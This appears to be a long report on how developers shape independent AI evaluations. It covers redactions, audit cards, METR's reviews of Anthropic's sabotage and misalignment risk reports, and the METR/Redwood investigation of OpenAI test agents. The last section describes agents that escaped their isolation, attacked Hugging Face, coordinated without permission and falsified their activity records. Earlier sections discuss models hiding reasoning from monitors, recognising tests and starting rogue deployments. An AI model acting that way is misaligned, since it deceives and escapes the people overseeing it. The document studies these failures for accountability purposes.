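- "The safeguards let through 41 of 200 harmful requests."
- A sentence giving the exact laboratory step that the model suggested to repair a failed procedure for growing a dangerous virus.

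The developer has never published the size of its models, and a competitor could use the figure to estimate the developer's costs. The team checks that the number is not already public, then replaces it with "a large model". The team based its conclusions on test scores, so it can truthfully state that the redaction did not affect them. If it had argued that the model was unusually dangerous for its size, it would have to say in its redaction statement that the missing number affected that conclusion.

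The developer also wants the failure rate removed, because 20.5% will alarm customers. Under SecureBio's rules, the figure stays, because the purpose of removing it is to conceal an unfavourable finding, whatever the developer calls its objection. The developer can still challenge the facts. Suppose it replies that six of the requests that got through were harmless. The team looks again and agrees about four, so it drops them and reports 37 of 196, or 18.9%. The team changes the figure only because the developer was right about those four requests.

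The team should remove the laboratory step, however, even if the developer doesn't object. SecureBio withholds biological details if they fall within the refusal set of BioTIER or if experts from universities, civil society and governments advise it to. BioTIER is a collection of prompts for testing whether models refuse dangerous questions and answer harmless ones. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the refusal set includes questions that models should refuse to answer for anyone. It also has 149 prompts about research with both beneficial and harmful uses, which models should answer only for verified researchers. Models should always answer a further 144 prompts, which are harmless.

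The published sentence might then read, "The model corrected an error that would have made the procedure fail." Readers learn that the model gave real help, but they can't judge how rare or difficult the correction was. The redaction leaves the team's conclusion unchanged but removes much of the evidence for it. A good redaction statement would include both facts. The team could also show the original sentence to a government biosecurity laboratory, much as BioTIER allows verified researchers to get answers that the public should not get.

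An advantage of SecureBio's criterion is that the developer doesn't decide what is too dangerous to publish. But SecureBio can apply its own refusal set without consulting anyone, so in an easy case it alone decides what the public may read. This is a smaller worry than a developer's veto because SecureBio has no product to protect, though it could still be too cautious.

### When the bad result is itself a trade secret

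Now suppose the developer sends some requests to a smaller, cheaper model when its servers are busy, and regards this way of saving money as a trade secret. The smaller model has weaker safeguards. The team doesn't know about the switch, but finds that the safeguards fail on 4% of harmful requests at quiet times and 34% at busy times. The developer asks the team to remove both figures because a competitor could work out the method from them. A competitor that also knew the smaller model fails on 64% of such requests could calculate that half of the busy-time requests go to that model, since 34% is midway between 4% and 64%.

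SecureBio withholds protected intellectual property, but it gives developers no authority to redact results "to conceal" unfavourable findings. These rules conflict when an unfavourable finding would reveal protected intellectual property, because "to conceal" can refer to either the developer's purpose or the redaction's effect. If it refers to purpose, a developer with a genuine secret may remove the finding, but if it refers to effect, the finding stays in the report even though it reveals the secret.

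The team can avoid most of the conflict by publishing less detail. If it sent equal numbers of requests at quiet and busy times, it can report an overall failure rate of 19% and add that the rate was much higher under some ordinary conditions. The developer keeps its method secret, and readers still learn about the failures. But customers don't learn that the model is less safe at busy times, so they can't avoid using it then.

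When even the rough figure would reveal the secret, the team should still publish its conclusion that the safeguards are inadequate, state that it has withheld the main evidence, and give the full result to the developer's board. AEF-1's analytic autonomy and SecureBio's rule against concealment mean little if a developer can remove a conclusion whenever a secret design caused the failure. Most failures have some cause inside the product, so the exception would soon cover almost all of them. The AI Evaluator Forum letter supports part of this solution by asking for prompt and unfiltered communication between embedded evaluators and boards.

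A serious objection to this solution is that the public would have to take an alarming conclusion on trust. The developer could reply that the team was wrong, and nobody outside could tell who was right. The team might therefore ask the developer to let another evaluator see the full evidence under the same duty of secrecy. It should also ask how long the secret will last. Once the product is on sale, any customer can send it requests at different times of day, so competitors may soon be able to find out for themselves anything they could learn from the figures.

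The letter gives public safety as a reason for redaction but not as a reason to override a trade secret, even when the danger is grave. A team that found a severe flaw could tell the board, but it would have no agreed right to warn the public if the board did nothing.

### Disputes, contracts and the right to refuse

If the developer insists that the failure rate is a trade secret and the team disagrees, SecureBio's rules imply that SecureBio decides, since the developer only identifies material for redaction. Neither the rules nor the Forum's letter names an arbiter. If the team publishes and the developer sues for breach of confidence, a court will decide, starting from the contract. The possibility of a lawsuit can influence a small non-profit long before anyone files one. The Forum's signatories ask for reasonable protection against retaliatory litigation, which suggests that they take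 this risk seriously.

AEF-1 can't override a contract that contradicts it. An approval right like OpenAI's gives the developer the authority that SecureBio's rules deny it. Those rules mention contracts with developers but don't specify which document prevails in a conflict. Adopting the standard can therefore help an evaluator most before it signs a contract, when it can ask the developer to remove the approval right or limit it to listed grounds.

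The wording of AEF-1 can also obscure a power that the developer has but hasn't used. The standard requires that the developer "did not exercise" any organisational or financial control, so a developer that has such control can meet the condition by not using it. An evaluator that reported redactions in the same way could truthfully say that nobody interfered with its draft, even if the developer could have blocked the whole report. METR's notes on OpenAI are more informative because they cover both what happened and what the contract allowed.

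An evaluator that can't get acceptable terms can refuse the work. SecureBio reserves the right to modify or decline an evaluation if protections against harmful use of its tests are inadequate, a provision it lists among its own additions to AEF-1. But nothing in its rules commits it to refuse a contract that gives the developer a right to approve the report, even though its ban on developers concealing findings would be hard to keep under such a contract.

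Refusal also carries risks, because the model may then reach the public without SecureBio's tests, or the developer may hire a less demanding evaluator. A standard reduces this problem if enough evaluators adopt it, because the developer then has fewer alternatives. Three named adopters probably aren't enough, particularly in fields other than biology where more firms can do the testing. In its letter, the Forum asks developers to embed several organisations and to support funding arrangements that continue after an unflattering report.

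### Audit cards

A developer's influence does less damage when readers know about it. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard set of background information for every evaluation report. An audit card covers six features:

- who the auditors are
- what they evaluated
- how they did it
- what access and resources they had
- how they were chosen and paid, which the paper calls integrity
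- what independent review the work received, and how readers can ask for corrections

Auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

Staufer and colleagues used these criteria to score 20 reports on frontier AI systems from October 2023 to February 2025. For each feature, a report got 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. The average was 1.25 for what the auditors evaluated, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity. No report got full marks on either of those last two. Seventeen scored zero on integrity, including all seven by outside evaluators, among them METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. At that time, readers of an independent evaluation could usually learn what the evaluator had tested but not how the developer had chosen or paid it.

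An audit card measures disclosure, whereas AEF-1 sets conditions that the evaluation must meet. Under the scoring system of Staufer and colleagues, a report can earn full marks for review without having had any, if the evaluators disclose and justify this. They could likewise disclose a developer's veto and still be subject to it. AEF-1 would be stricter in that case, at least if evaluators read analytic autonomy as incompatible with a veto. The card covers more thoroughly how the developer picked the evaluator, which can affect the findings before anyone runs a test.

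"Review" on the card means a check of the methods by independent experts, not the developer's reading of the draft. An evaluator could therefore describe its expert review in full without mentioning that the developer had a right to block publication. The card could include an entry for what the contract allowed the developer to change or stop, but evaluators bound by OpenAI's published confidentiality clause would first need OpenAI's permission to fill it in.

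## METR's reviews of Anthropic and its report on four developers

In the cases so far, the evaluators mostly tested a model themselves and wrote up the results. Since August 2025, METR has also reviewed risk reports written by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR judges whether the argument holds.

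Anthropic removes some passages from its own report before publishing it. METR has read the full text and can tell the public whether the removals are reasonable. Anthropic then reads METR's review before publication and may remove material from that too.

Anthropic doesn't have to invite these reviews. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing severe risks, commits it only to "work towards a practice of" seeking public external review, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the reviews.

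By November 2026, METR had published five reviews. It agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion every time but became much more critical of the case Anthropic made.

| Review | Subject | METR on the conclusion | METR on the case for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed that the risk was very low | Mostly adequate |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible | Several weak claims |
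| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Agreed that the risk was very low | Inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in the models of July 2026 | Agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low | Far from adequate |
| November 2026 | Automated research by the models of July 2026 | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might have crossed a warning threshold | Understated how fast progress was accelerating |

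The reviews cover different models and risks, so the table doesn't show that Anthropic's reasoning got worse. Low risk is also harder to show for a more capable model.

### The pilot review of October 2025

Anthropic's first report was about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of its successors. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. They argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

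For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the risk report with and without redactions, a review by its own staff, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a capability threshold. It also let METR talk to Apollo Research about an early version of the model. Anthropic completed an assurance checklist from METR, like the one METR had used for GPT-5, but METR could publish only the questions.

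One answer on that checklist, about the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before responding), turned out to be doubtful. If a developer penalises a model in training for writing about bad behaviour, the model may learn to leave such thoughts out of the reasoning that people monitor. Anthropic first indicated that it had put negligible training pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic deserves credit for finding and reporting the evidence against its own answer, but it might never have looked if METR had accepted that answer.

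METR also tried to check the answers without relying on the company, by asking to interview employees who had not seen the completed checklist and so could not simply repeat the official position. Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR interviewed only one person before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. The method is good, but one interview gives little assurance about a long list of technical claims.

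METR's main disagreement was about what Opus 4 might do without writing anything down. The model might have learned to recognise a test, or to act on a bad motive, by something like instinct, and Anthropic's alignment tests and monitoring might then miss the problem. METR considered this unlikely and thought the model too limited to pose a significant sabotage risk in any case.

Anthropic had asked METR to judge the redactions in the risk report on four criteria:

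- their general nature and extent
- whether the reasons that Anthropic gave in public were sound
- whether they struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's
- whether they were material to any of METR's disagreements with the report

METR approved the redactions, which covered details of training, data filtering and internal research. Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. Only two kinds of redacted information were material to METR's assessment: an estimate of how much more computation, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and the differences between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic stated in the public version that it had shared this information with METR. Readers could then see what kind of fact was missing and which claim it supported, although METR could not directly verify the computation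 estimate.

A mutual non-disclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication, and Anthropic made no changes. METR said it had the same informal understanding with Anthropic about the purpose of this review as it had with OpenAI.

### Reviews of the first and the revised version

Anthropic revised the pilot report as METR commented on it. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published review listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new, and gave the earlier totals in a footnote. The exchange improved the report, but it also let Anthropic fix many of its mistakes before the public learned of them. Readers could not tell which parts of the argument had been sound from the start and which METR had helped to fix.

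METR changed this for the next report. Anthropic sent METR a report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, received a draft review two weeks later, and sent back a revised report on 3 March. METR published a separate review of each version and recommended reading the first, because it assessed the report METR originally received. METR wrote the second to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

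METR listed nine issues that the second review left out: two significant, six minor, and one that METR had already settled in private. One of the nine was METR's objection that Anthropic's central argument considered mainly the misalignment that could come from reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model earns rewards for its results. METR thought other stages could also cause misalignment, by which it means a model acting on goals that its developers did not intend. Someone who read only the second review would not know that the original argument had this gap. Knowing about it helps in judging Anthropic's next report, especially any part that no outsider has checked.

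The two largest disagreements in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) were about evidence. METR thought Opus 4.6 could probably recognise many of Anthropic's artificial test scenarios, so its good behaviour in them proved less than Anthropic claimed. METR also wanted better evidence of what the model could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that the model could, with better tools, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three of the 16 had first called this likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their minds after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

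METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

### Redactions and omissions

The public version of the Opus 4.6 report had five redactions. Anthropic said that four protected intellectual property and one protected public safety. METR corrected two of these explanations. One of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and the safety redaction also protected Anthropic's own security. METR thought all five redactions were reasonable but said that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

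These judgements cover only text that Anthropic had written into the report and then removed. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions in private, and METR did not assess whether those answers belonged in the report. Some answers led METR to drop an objection. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models, and METR wanted an analysis of the cause. METR withdrew the point after Anthropic explained the cause privately. Readers learn that an explanation exists and satisfied METR, but not what it is. METR labelled such cases as resolved by private correspondence, which helps because an omission, unlike a redaction, leaves no mark in the report.

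Anthropic's private answers to METR didn't always help the company. It told METR about methodological problems in a test of whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, and said the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught.

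Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's review and could also veto its publication. METR rephrased one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training between models, and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing detail. METR could disclose that a redaction had happened. It could also say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed a missing review if Anthropic had used its veto. METR said it wanted future agreements to limit publication review to redactions.

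### The review of May 2026

METR next reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Claude model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic again provided non-public material, and METR also drew on what it had learned in its previous review. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), there were no specific redactions to comment on this time, and METR did not review what Anthropic had chosen to exclude.

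METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The employee survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and its questions were badly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. The argument dealt with full automation, although AI could speed up AI research considerably, and create risks, before it could do the work alone.

On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because, since the model's release, METR's own tests had suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do such research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one of those fields. Summarizing this review as "METR agrees with Anthropic" was therefore accurate but very misleading. METR again published reviews of an original and an updated version and directed readers to the original.

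### October 2026: agreement for different reasons

Anthropic published its next report in August 2026, covering its models as of 15 July. The report is 186 pages long and deals with misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

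The reviewers had less material than METR had in the pilot. They read only Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced wider access for outside evaluators. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but changed none of their conclusions.

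Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk from misalignment was low because its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely, and safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly for the first reason. They thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

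The reviewers also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because they had seen examples in the internal report that Anthropic withheld from the public version.

It may seem that the withheld examples did not matter much, because the reviewers still agreed with Anthropic. Some invented numbers show why they did. Let *c* be the chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, *m* the chance that a capable model would try, and *f* the chance that the safeguards would then fail. The risk is

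*R* = *c* × *m* × *f*

Suppose *m* is 10%, readers of the public report would estimate *f* at 10%, and someone who had seen the withheld examples would estimate it at 40%.

| Chance that the model is capable | Risk on the public evidence | Risk on the full evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 2% |

The withheld evidence makes the risk four times as high in both rows. For the weaker model, both figures are low, so the evidence doesn't alter the verdict. For the more capable model, the evidence could change whether anyone should release it. A reviewer who reported only whether the redactions had changed the conclusion could truthfully say no for the weaker model, and readers would keep trusting the monitoring until the safety of a stronger model depended on it. Jurkovic and colleagues were therefore right to report that the evidence had changed their reasons.

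Other evidence also suggests that Anthropic's public report was too reassuring. Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 internal documents and asked it to assess how candid the report was. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the model's review found the report mostly candid, but found one section more reassuring than the full record allowed and noted that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair and published it. A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, and the missing incident may be unrelated to the examples that METR's reviewers saw. Still, the model's criticism drew on internal documents and pointed in the same direction as theirs.

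### Using a conclusion whose evidence is hidden

A reader of the October review knows that the monitoring is worse than it looks, but not how much worse or in what way. That justifies trusting the monitoring less, but it isn't enough to work out which kinds of bad behaviour the monitoring would miss or whether a proposed repair would help.

Readers do have some reason to believe the claim. Anthropic knew what the withheld examples were, had a motive to dispute METR's interpretation of them, and could have blocked the review, but it let the criticism stand. In the case of Opus 4.6, private evidence moved METR's view in the company's favour, which shows that METR does not treat everything it sees in confidence as damaging to the company. These points don't prove that METR's interpretation is correct, and the reviewers may have worded it more mildly because Anthropic had a veto.

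Hidden evidence is also hard to combine with other evidence. A newspaper may already have described a failure of Anthropic's monitoring, for example. The review adds little if that failure was one of METR's examples, but the reader should be considerably more worried if METR found a separate one. Only someone who has seen the examples can tell, so the reader risks counting one failure twice or ignoring a second.

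METR faced a more extreme version of this problem two weeks later. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November with a long assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, with access to interviews, training data and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty, and was told that AI was mostly assisting researchers and not yet working alone. In May, METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking this possibility.

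METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also found that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The terms were better than in October in that METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything those conclusions depended on. However, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal. It gave readers a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The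 table appears in uncutnews.ch's German version of the assessment, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a serious argument. If a technique had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research, a description of it would be a trade secret, a possible hazard and the best evidence for METR's conclusion. But Anthropic benefits commercially from the secrecy it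 recommends on safety grounds, and no outsider decided how to weigh the risks of disclosure against the need to check METR's work.

The November redactions also require readers to trust both METR's judgement and its honesty. When the evidence is clear, readers only need to trust the evaluator to describe it honestly. Here much of it allowed several interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. A good reputation therefore resolves less of the doubt, and a second team with the same access would be more useful than further assurances from METR.

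METR's conclusion was still specific enough for outsiders to use. Days later, Anthropic said in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not cross the company's threshold for automated research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi argued that Anthropic could not say this with confidence after METR had estimated the acceleration at about 1.9 times and possibly as high as 3. thezvi did not need the redacted evidence to make this argument. The October finding about monitoring is much harder to use this way because it came without a figure.

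### The Frontier Risk Report

In late 2025, METR planned to assess each company as a whole, rather than one model at a time, and to combine the results in public reports on the industry. It published the first of these, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in May 2026. For that report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going.

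In the report, METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on its own without human knowledge or permission. METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It gave agents open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure, and collected incidents in which agents had knowingly gone beyond what a user allowed. It also used the results of a three-week exercise in which a METR employee attacked Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them robust against serious efforts to stop them.

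METR handled the confidential information in four steps:

1. It wrote a private report for each company.
2. Each company decided which non-public information about itself METR could disclose. It could have details redacted or made anonymous.
3. METR wrote the public report, which no company had a right to approve.
4. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy. It then made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

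The companies controlled which facts about themselves were disclosed, and METR controlled the argument and the conclusions. This was clearly better than the arrangement for METR's March review, over which Anthropic held a veto. The October review, which was subject to a full veto, looks like a step back by comparison.

But each company could also leave the exercise at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not tell anyone. This gave each company something close to a veto over findings about itself. If five companies had begun and the one with by far the weakest safeguards had left after reading its private report, METR would have published an accurate account of the other four, but readers would have had too favourable an impression of the industry. They could not have detected this from the report, because the list of participants would have looked complete.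 Anthropic gave up this kind of secrecy when it let METR announce that it was reviewing the Opus 4.6 report.

METR offered the silent exit partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. It said the same concern had influenced smaller decisions, such as how strongly to resist a redaction, and that it had a relatively high bar for pushing back. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Avoiding comparisons probably made agreement easier, because each of the four companies had a reason to object to any detail that made it look worse than its competitors. But it also removed information that customers, employees and regulators could have used. When METR attributes a weakness to an unnamed participant, none of the four is under much pressure to fix it.

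### What the redaction statement covers

METR placed a "redaction summary statement" near the top of the Frontier Risk Report. In it, METR said there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions" from any participating company, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

This kind of statement developed over several evaluations. After the GPT-5 report, readers got a list of the redactions only because someone asked on a forum. In the pilot review, METR had to say whether the redactions to Anthropic's own report were material. By March 2026, METR could disclose redactions to its own text, and it explained them in an appendix. The Frontier Risk Report moved the disclosure to the front, before the findings, and METR used a similar statement in its August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In the November work on Anthropic, METR had an explicit right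 to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them significantly.

The statement gives readers assurance because, if a company had removed the main evidence for one of METR's conclusions, METR would have had to say so or publish something false under its own name. A company therefore can't hide a central fact and still have the report appear complete, unless it leaves the exercise.

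But the assurance depends on METR's judgement of what was important, which METR called subjective. It noted a redaction explicitly only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR neither marked these removals nor qualified its assurance. If METR supports a claim with ten examples and companies remove six, readers lose more than half of the evidence, even if each of the six is unimportant by itself.

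The statement also doesn't apply to information that a company never gave METR, or to a company that withdrew, since that company would no longer be a participant. It covers whether METR thinks readers are missing something that was important to METR's own conclusions. It could be true even if readers lacked all the information relevant to a different question, such as which of the four companies monitors its agents worst.

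## The METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an environment meant to isolate them, worked together without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and announced this the next day.

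OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may not be trustworthy. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, appeared on 26 August 2026. OpenAI had a good deal of control over what they could study, but less over what they concluded.

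### The agreed terms

The parties reached an agreement on 29 July, and OpenAI (2026) announced the same day that METR and Redwood would publish their terms, scope and findings. After this announcement, people would have noticed if no report appeared.

The agreement set seven questions:

- which models took part, and whether OpenAI used them internally or only for testing
- what instructions the agents had
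- what the agents did, and in what order
- how they reasoned, and how their reasoning changed
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they collaborated significantly, and how
- whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour

OpenAI asked for the last question. The question is fair, because the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into by the intended route, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. It is also the question most likely to shift some blame from the models to the test.

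The other six resemble questions in a post about how outsiders should investigate such an incident, which METR had published the day before the agreement. That post also covered whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement left these topics out. OpenAI may have objected to them, or two days may have been too short. Because METR published its preferred questions first, readers can compare the agreed scope with them.

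OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It said a model first gained administrator access to an important internal system on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The investigators' transcripts supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope.

The evidence covered much less than those 18 days. The investigators saw one transcript from before 6 July, which they had asked for, and almost everything else dated from 7 July or later. For most of the earlier period, they relied on OpenAI's assurance that they weren't missing any critical steps.

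The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation, its planned remedies, and the attack on OpenAI's systems, which continued until 19 July.

Following its usual policy, METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. The credits are less of a temptation than a fee because nobody can keep them as income. But few non-profits could afford to spend that much on six days of work, so a developer that supplies the credits can affect how deeply an investigation goes.

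### How two days became six

The original plan gave the investigators two days at OpenAI's offices, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. They asked for more and received about 200 others, along with a full copy of the main message board that the agents had used to communicate. The copy arrived late on the last day. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

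On 3 August, the METR and Redwood team gave OpenAI a choice between supplying much broader data and publishing sooner with a clear account of the gaps. OpenAI chose to publish sooner, saying the data would take substantial time to assemble, but invited the team back for 5 and 6 August.

During that visit the investigators measured how much they were missing. They drew 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written those 15. They found three transcripts. OpenAI searched again and found six. It then ran a larger check, which indicated that the roughly 285 transcripts held about 30% of the relevant activity.

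The likely reason is that OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, which mostly finds agents that did what the company already knew about. For a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI used a simpler rule, close to one the investigators had proposed, and looked for every agent that had interacted with the main message board from 7 to 13 July. This brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. When the team repeated its test with 100 new messages, it traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and believed it had identified the source of six more.

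Greenblatt wrote on X that the team did not learn until the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own activity records, that one agent had a leading role in organising the others, or how the agents' various projects fitted together. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) dates the discovery of the falsified records to the second-to-last day. The team found clear evidence of falsification in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, and all the cases it saw were small tests.

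Falsified records matter even on this scale, because outside evaluators who read a developer's logs have to assume that the logs show what the model did. If OpenAI had published after the second visit, the report would have described the attack without raising this doubt about the evidence for it.

The investigators discovered the falsification only partly because they had more data. If it was as common in the first 285 transcripts as in the full set, about 20 of those transcripts contained it. The investigators had worked with them on two visits without noticing it, and an earlier automated search for deception had also missed it. A developer could therefore hand over every record and still limit the findings by allowing only two days to read them.

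OpenAI deserves credit for both extensions, which were not in the original plan. But the investigators had some leverage because they were free to publish the limits of their evidence. After the second visit, OpenAI could expect them to report that they had seen only a minority of the relevant activity, and supplying the rest was a good way to avoid that.

### Analysis with OpenAI's own model

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read. The investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's public model, for most of the analysis. Sol was also one of the two models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack.

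These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made many mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when it drew a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it described a plainly malicious and deceptive act without making the malice and deception clear. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the same act, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning.

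The investigators warned their account might therefore be too charitable to the agents. They did not catch Sol lying, but they could not rule it out and were not confident they would have noticed. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", though the team checked the most important claims by hand. The team said it could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

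This reliance on Sol gave OpenAI another kind of influence. The company raised the team's usage limit for the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and switched off safety filters that had obstructed the analysis. Both decisions helped a great deal, and OpenAI could have refused either. A model from another developer would have been a useful check on Sol, but to use one, OpenAI would have had to send a secret model's reasoning through a competitor's servers. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own machines would have avoided that problem.

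The investigators could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to everyone, including its own researchers. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it meant the investigators could study only what the model had done and could not test how it would act in other circumstances.

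### What OpenAI could change in the report

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Almost all the evidence was non-public when the team arrived, so this power was much broader than the one the AI Evaluator Forum asked for a month later, which allowed redaction only for listed reasons. It was narrower than the approval right in METR's reports on OpenAI's models, because OpenAI could not use it to hide how limited the investigation had been.

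OpenAI responded to drafts four times between 2 and 24 August. Where it removed something important, OpenAI and the investigators tried to agree on wording to describe the omission. Readers can see, for example, that OpenAI removed some context about how the main model was trained and used.

In one of the marked redactions, OpenAI removed the investigators' reasons for an estimate but left the estimate itself. The estimate was of how much of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because of resets, which returned an agent's computer to an earlier state. The investigators calculated 7.5%, thought this was too high, and settled on 3–4%. Readers cannot check why they roughly halved the figure. Little depends on it, but the same kind of redaction would be much more serious if it affected an estimate of risk.

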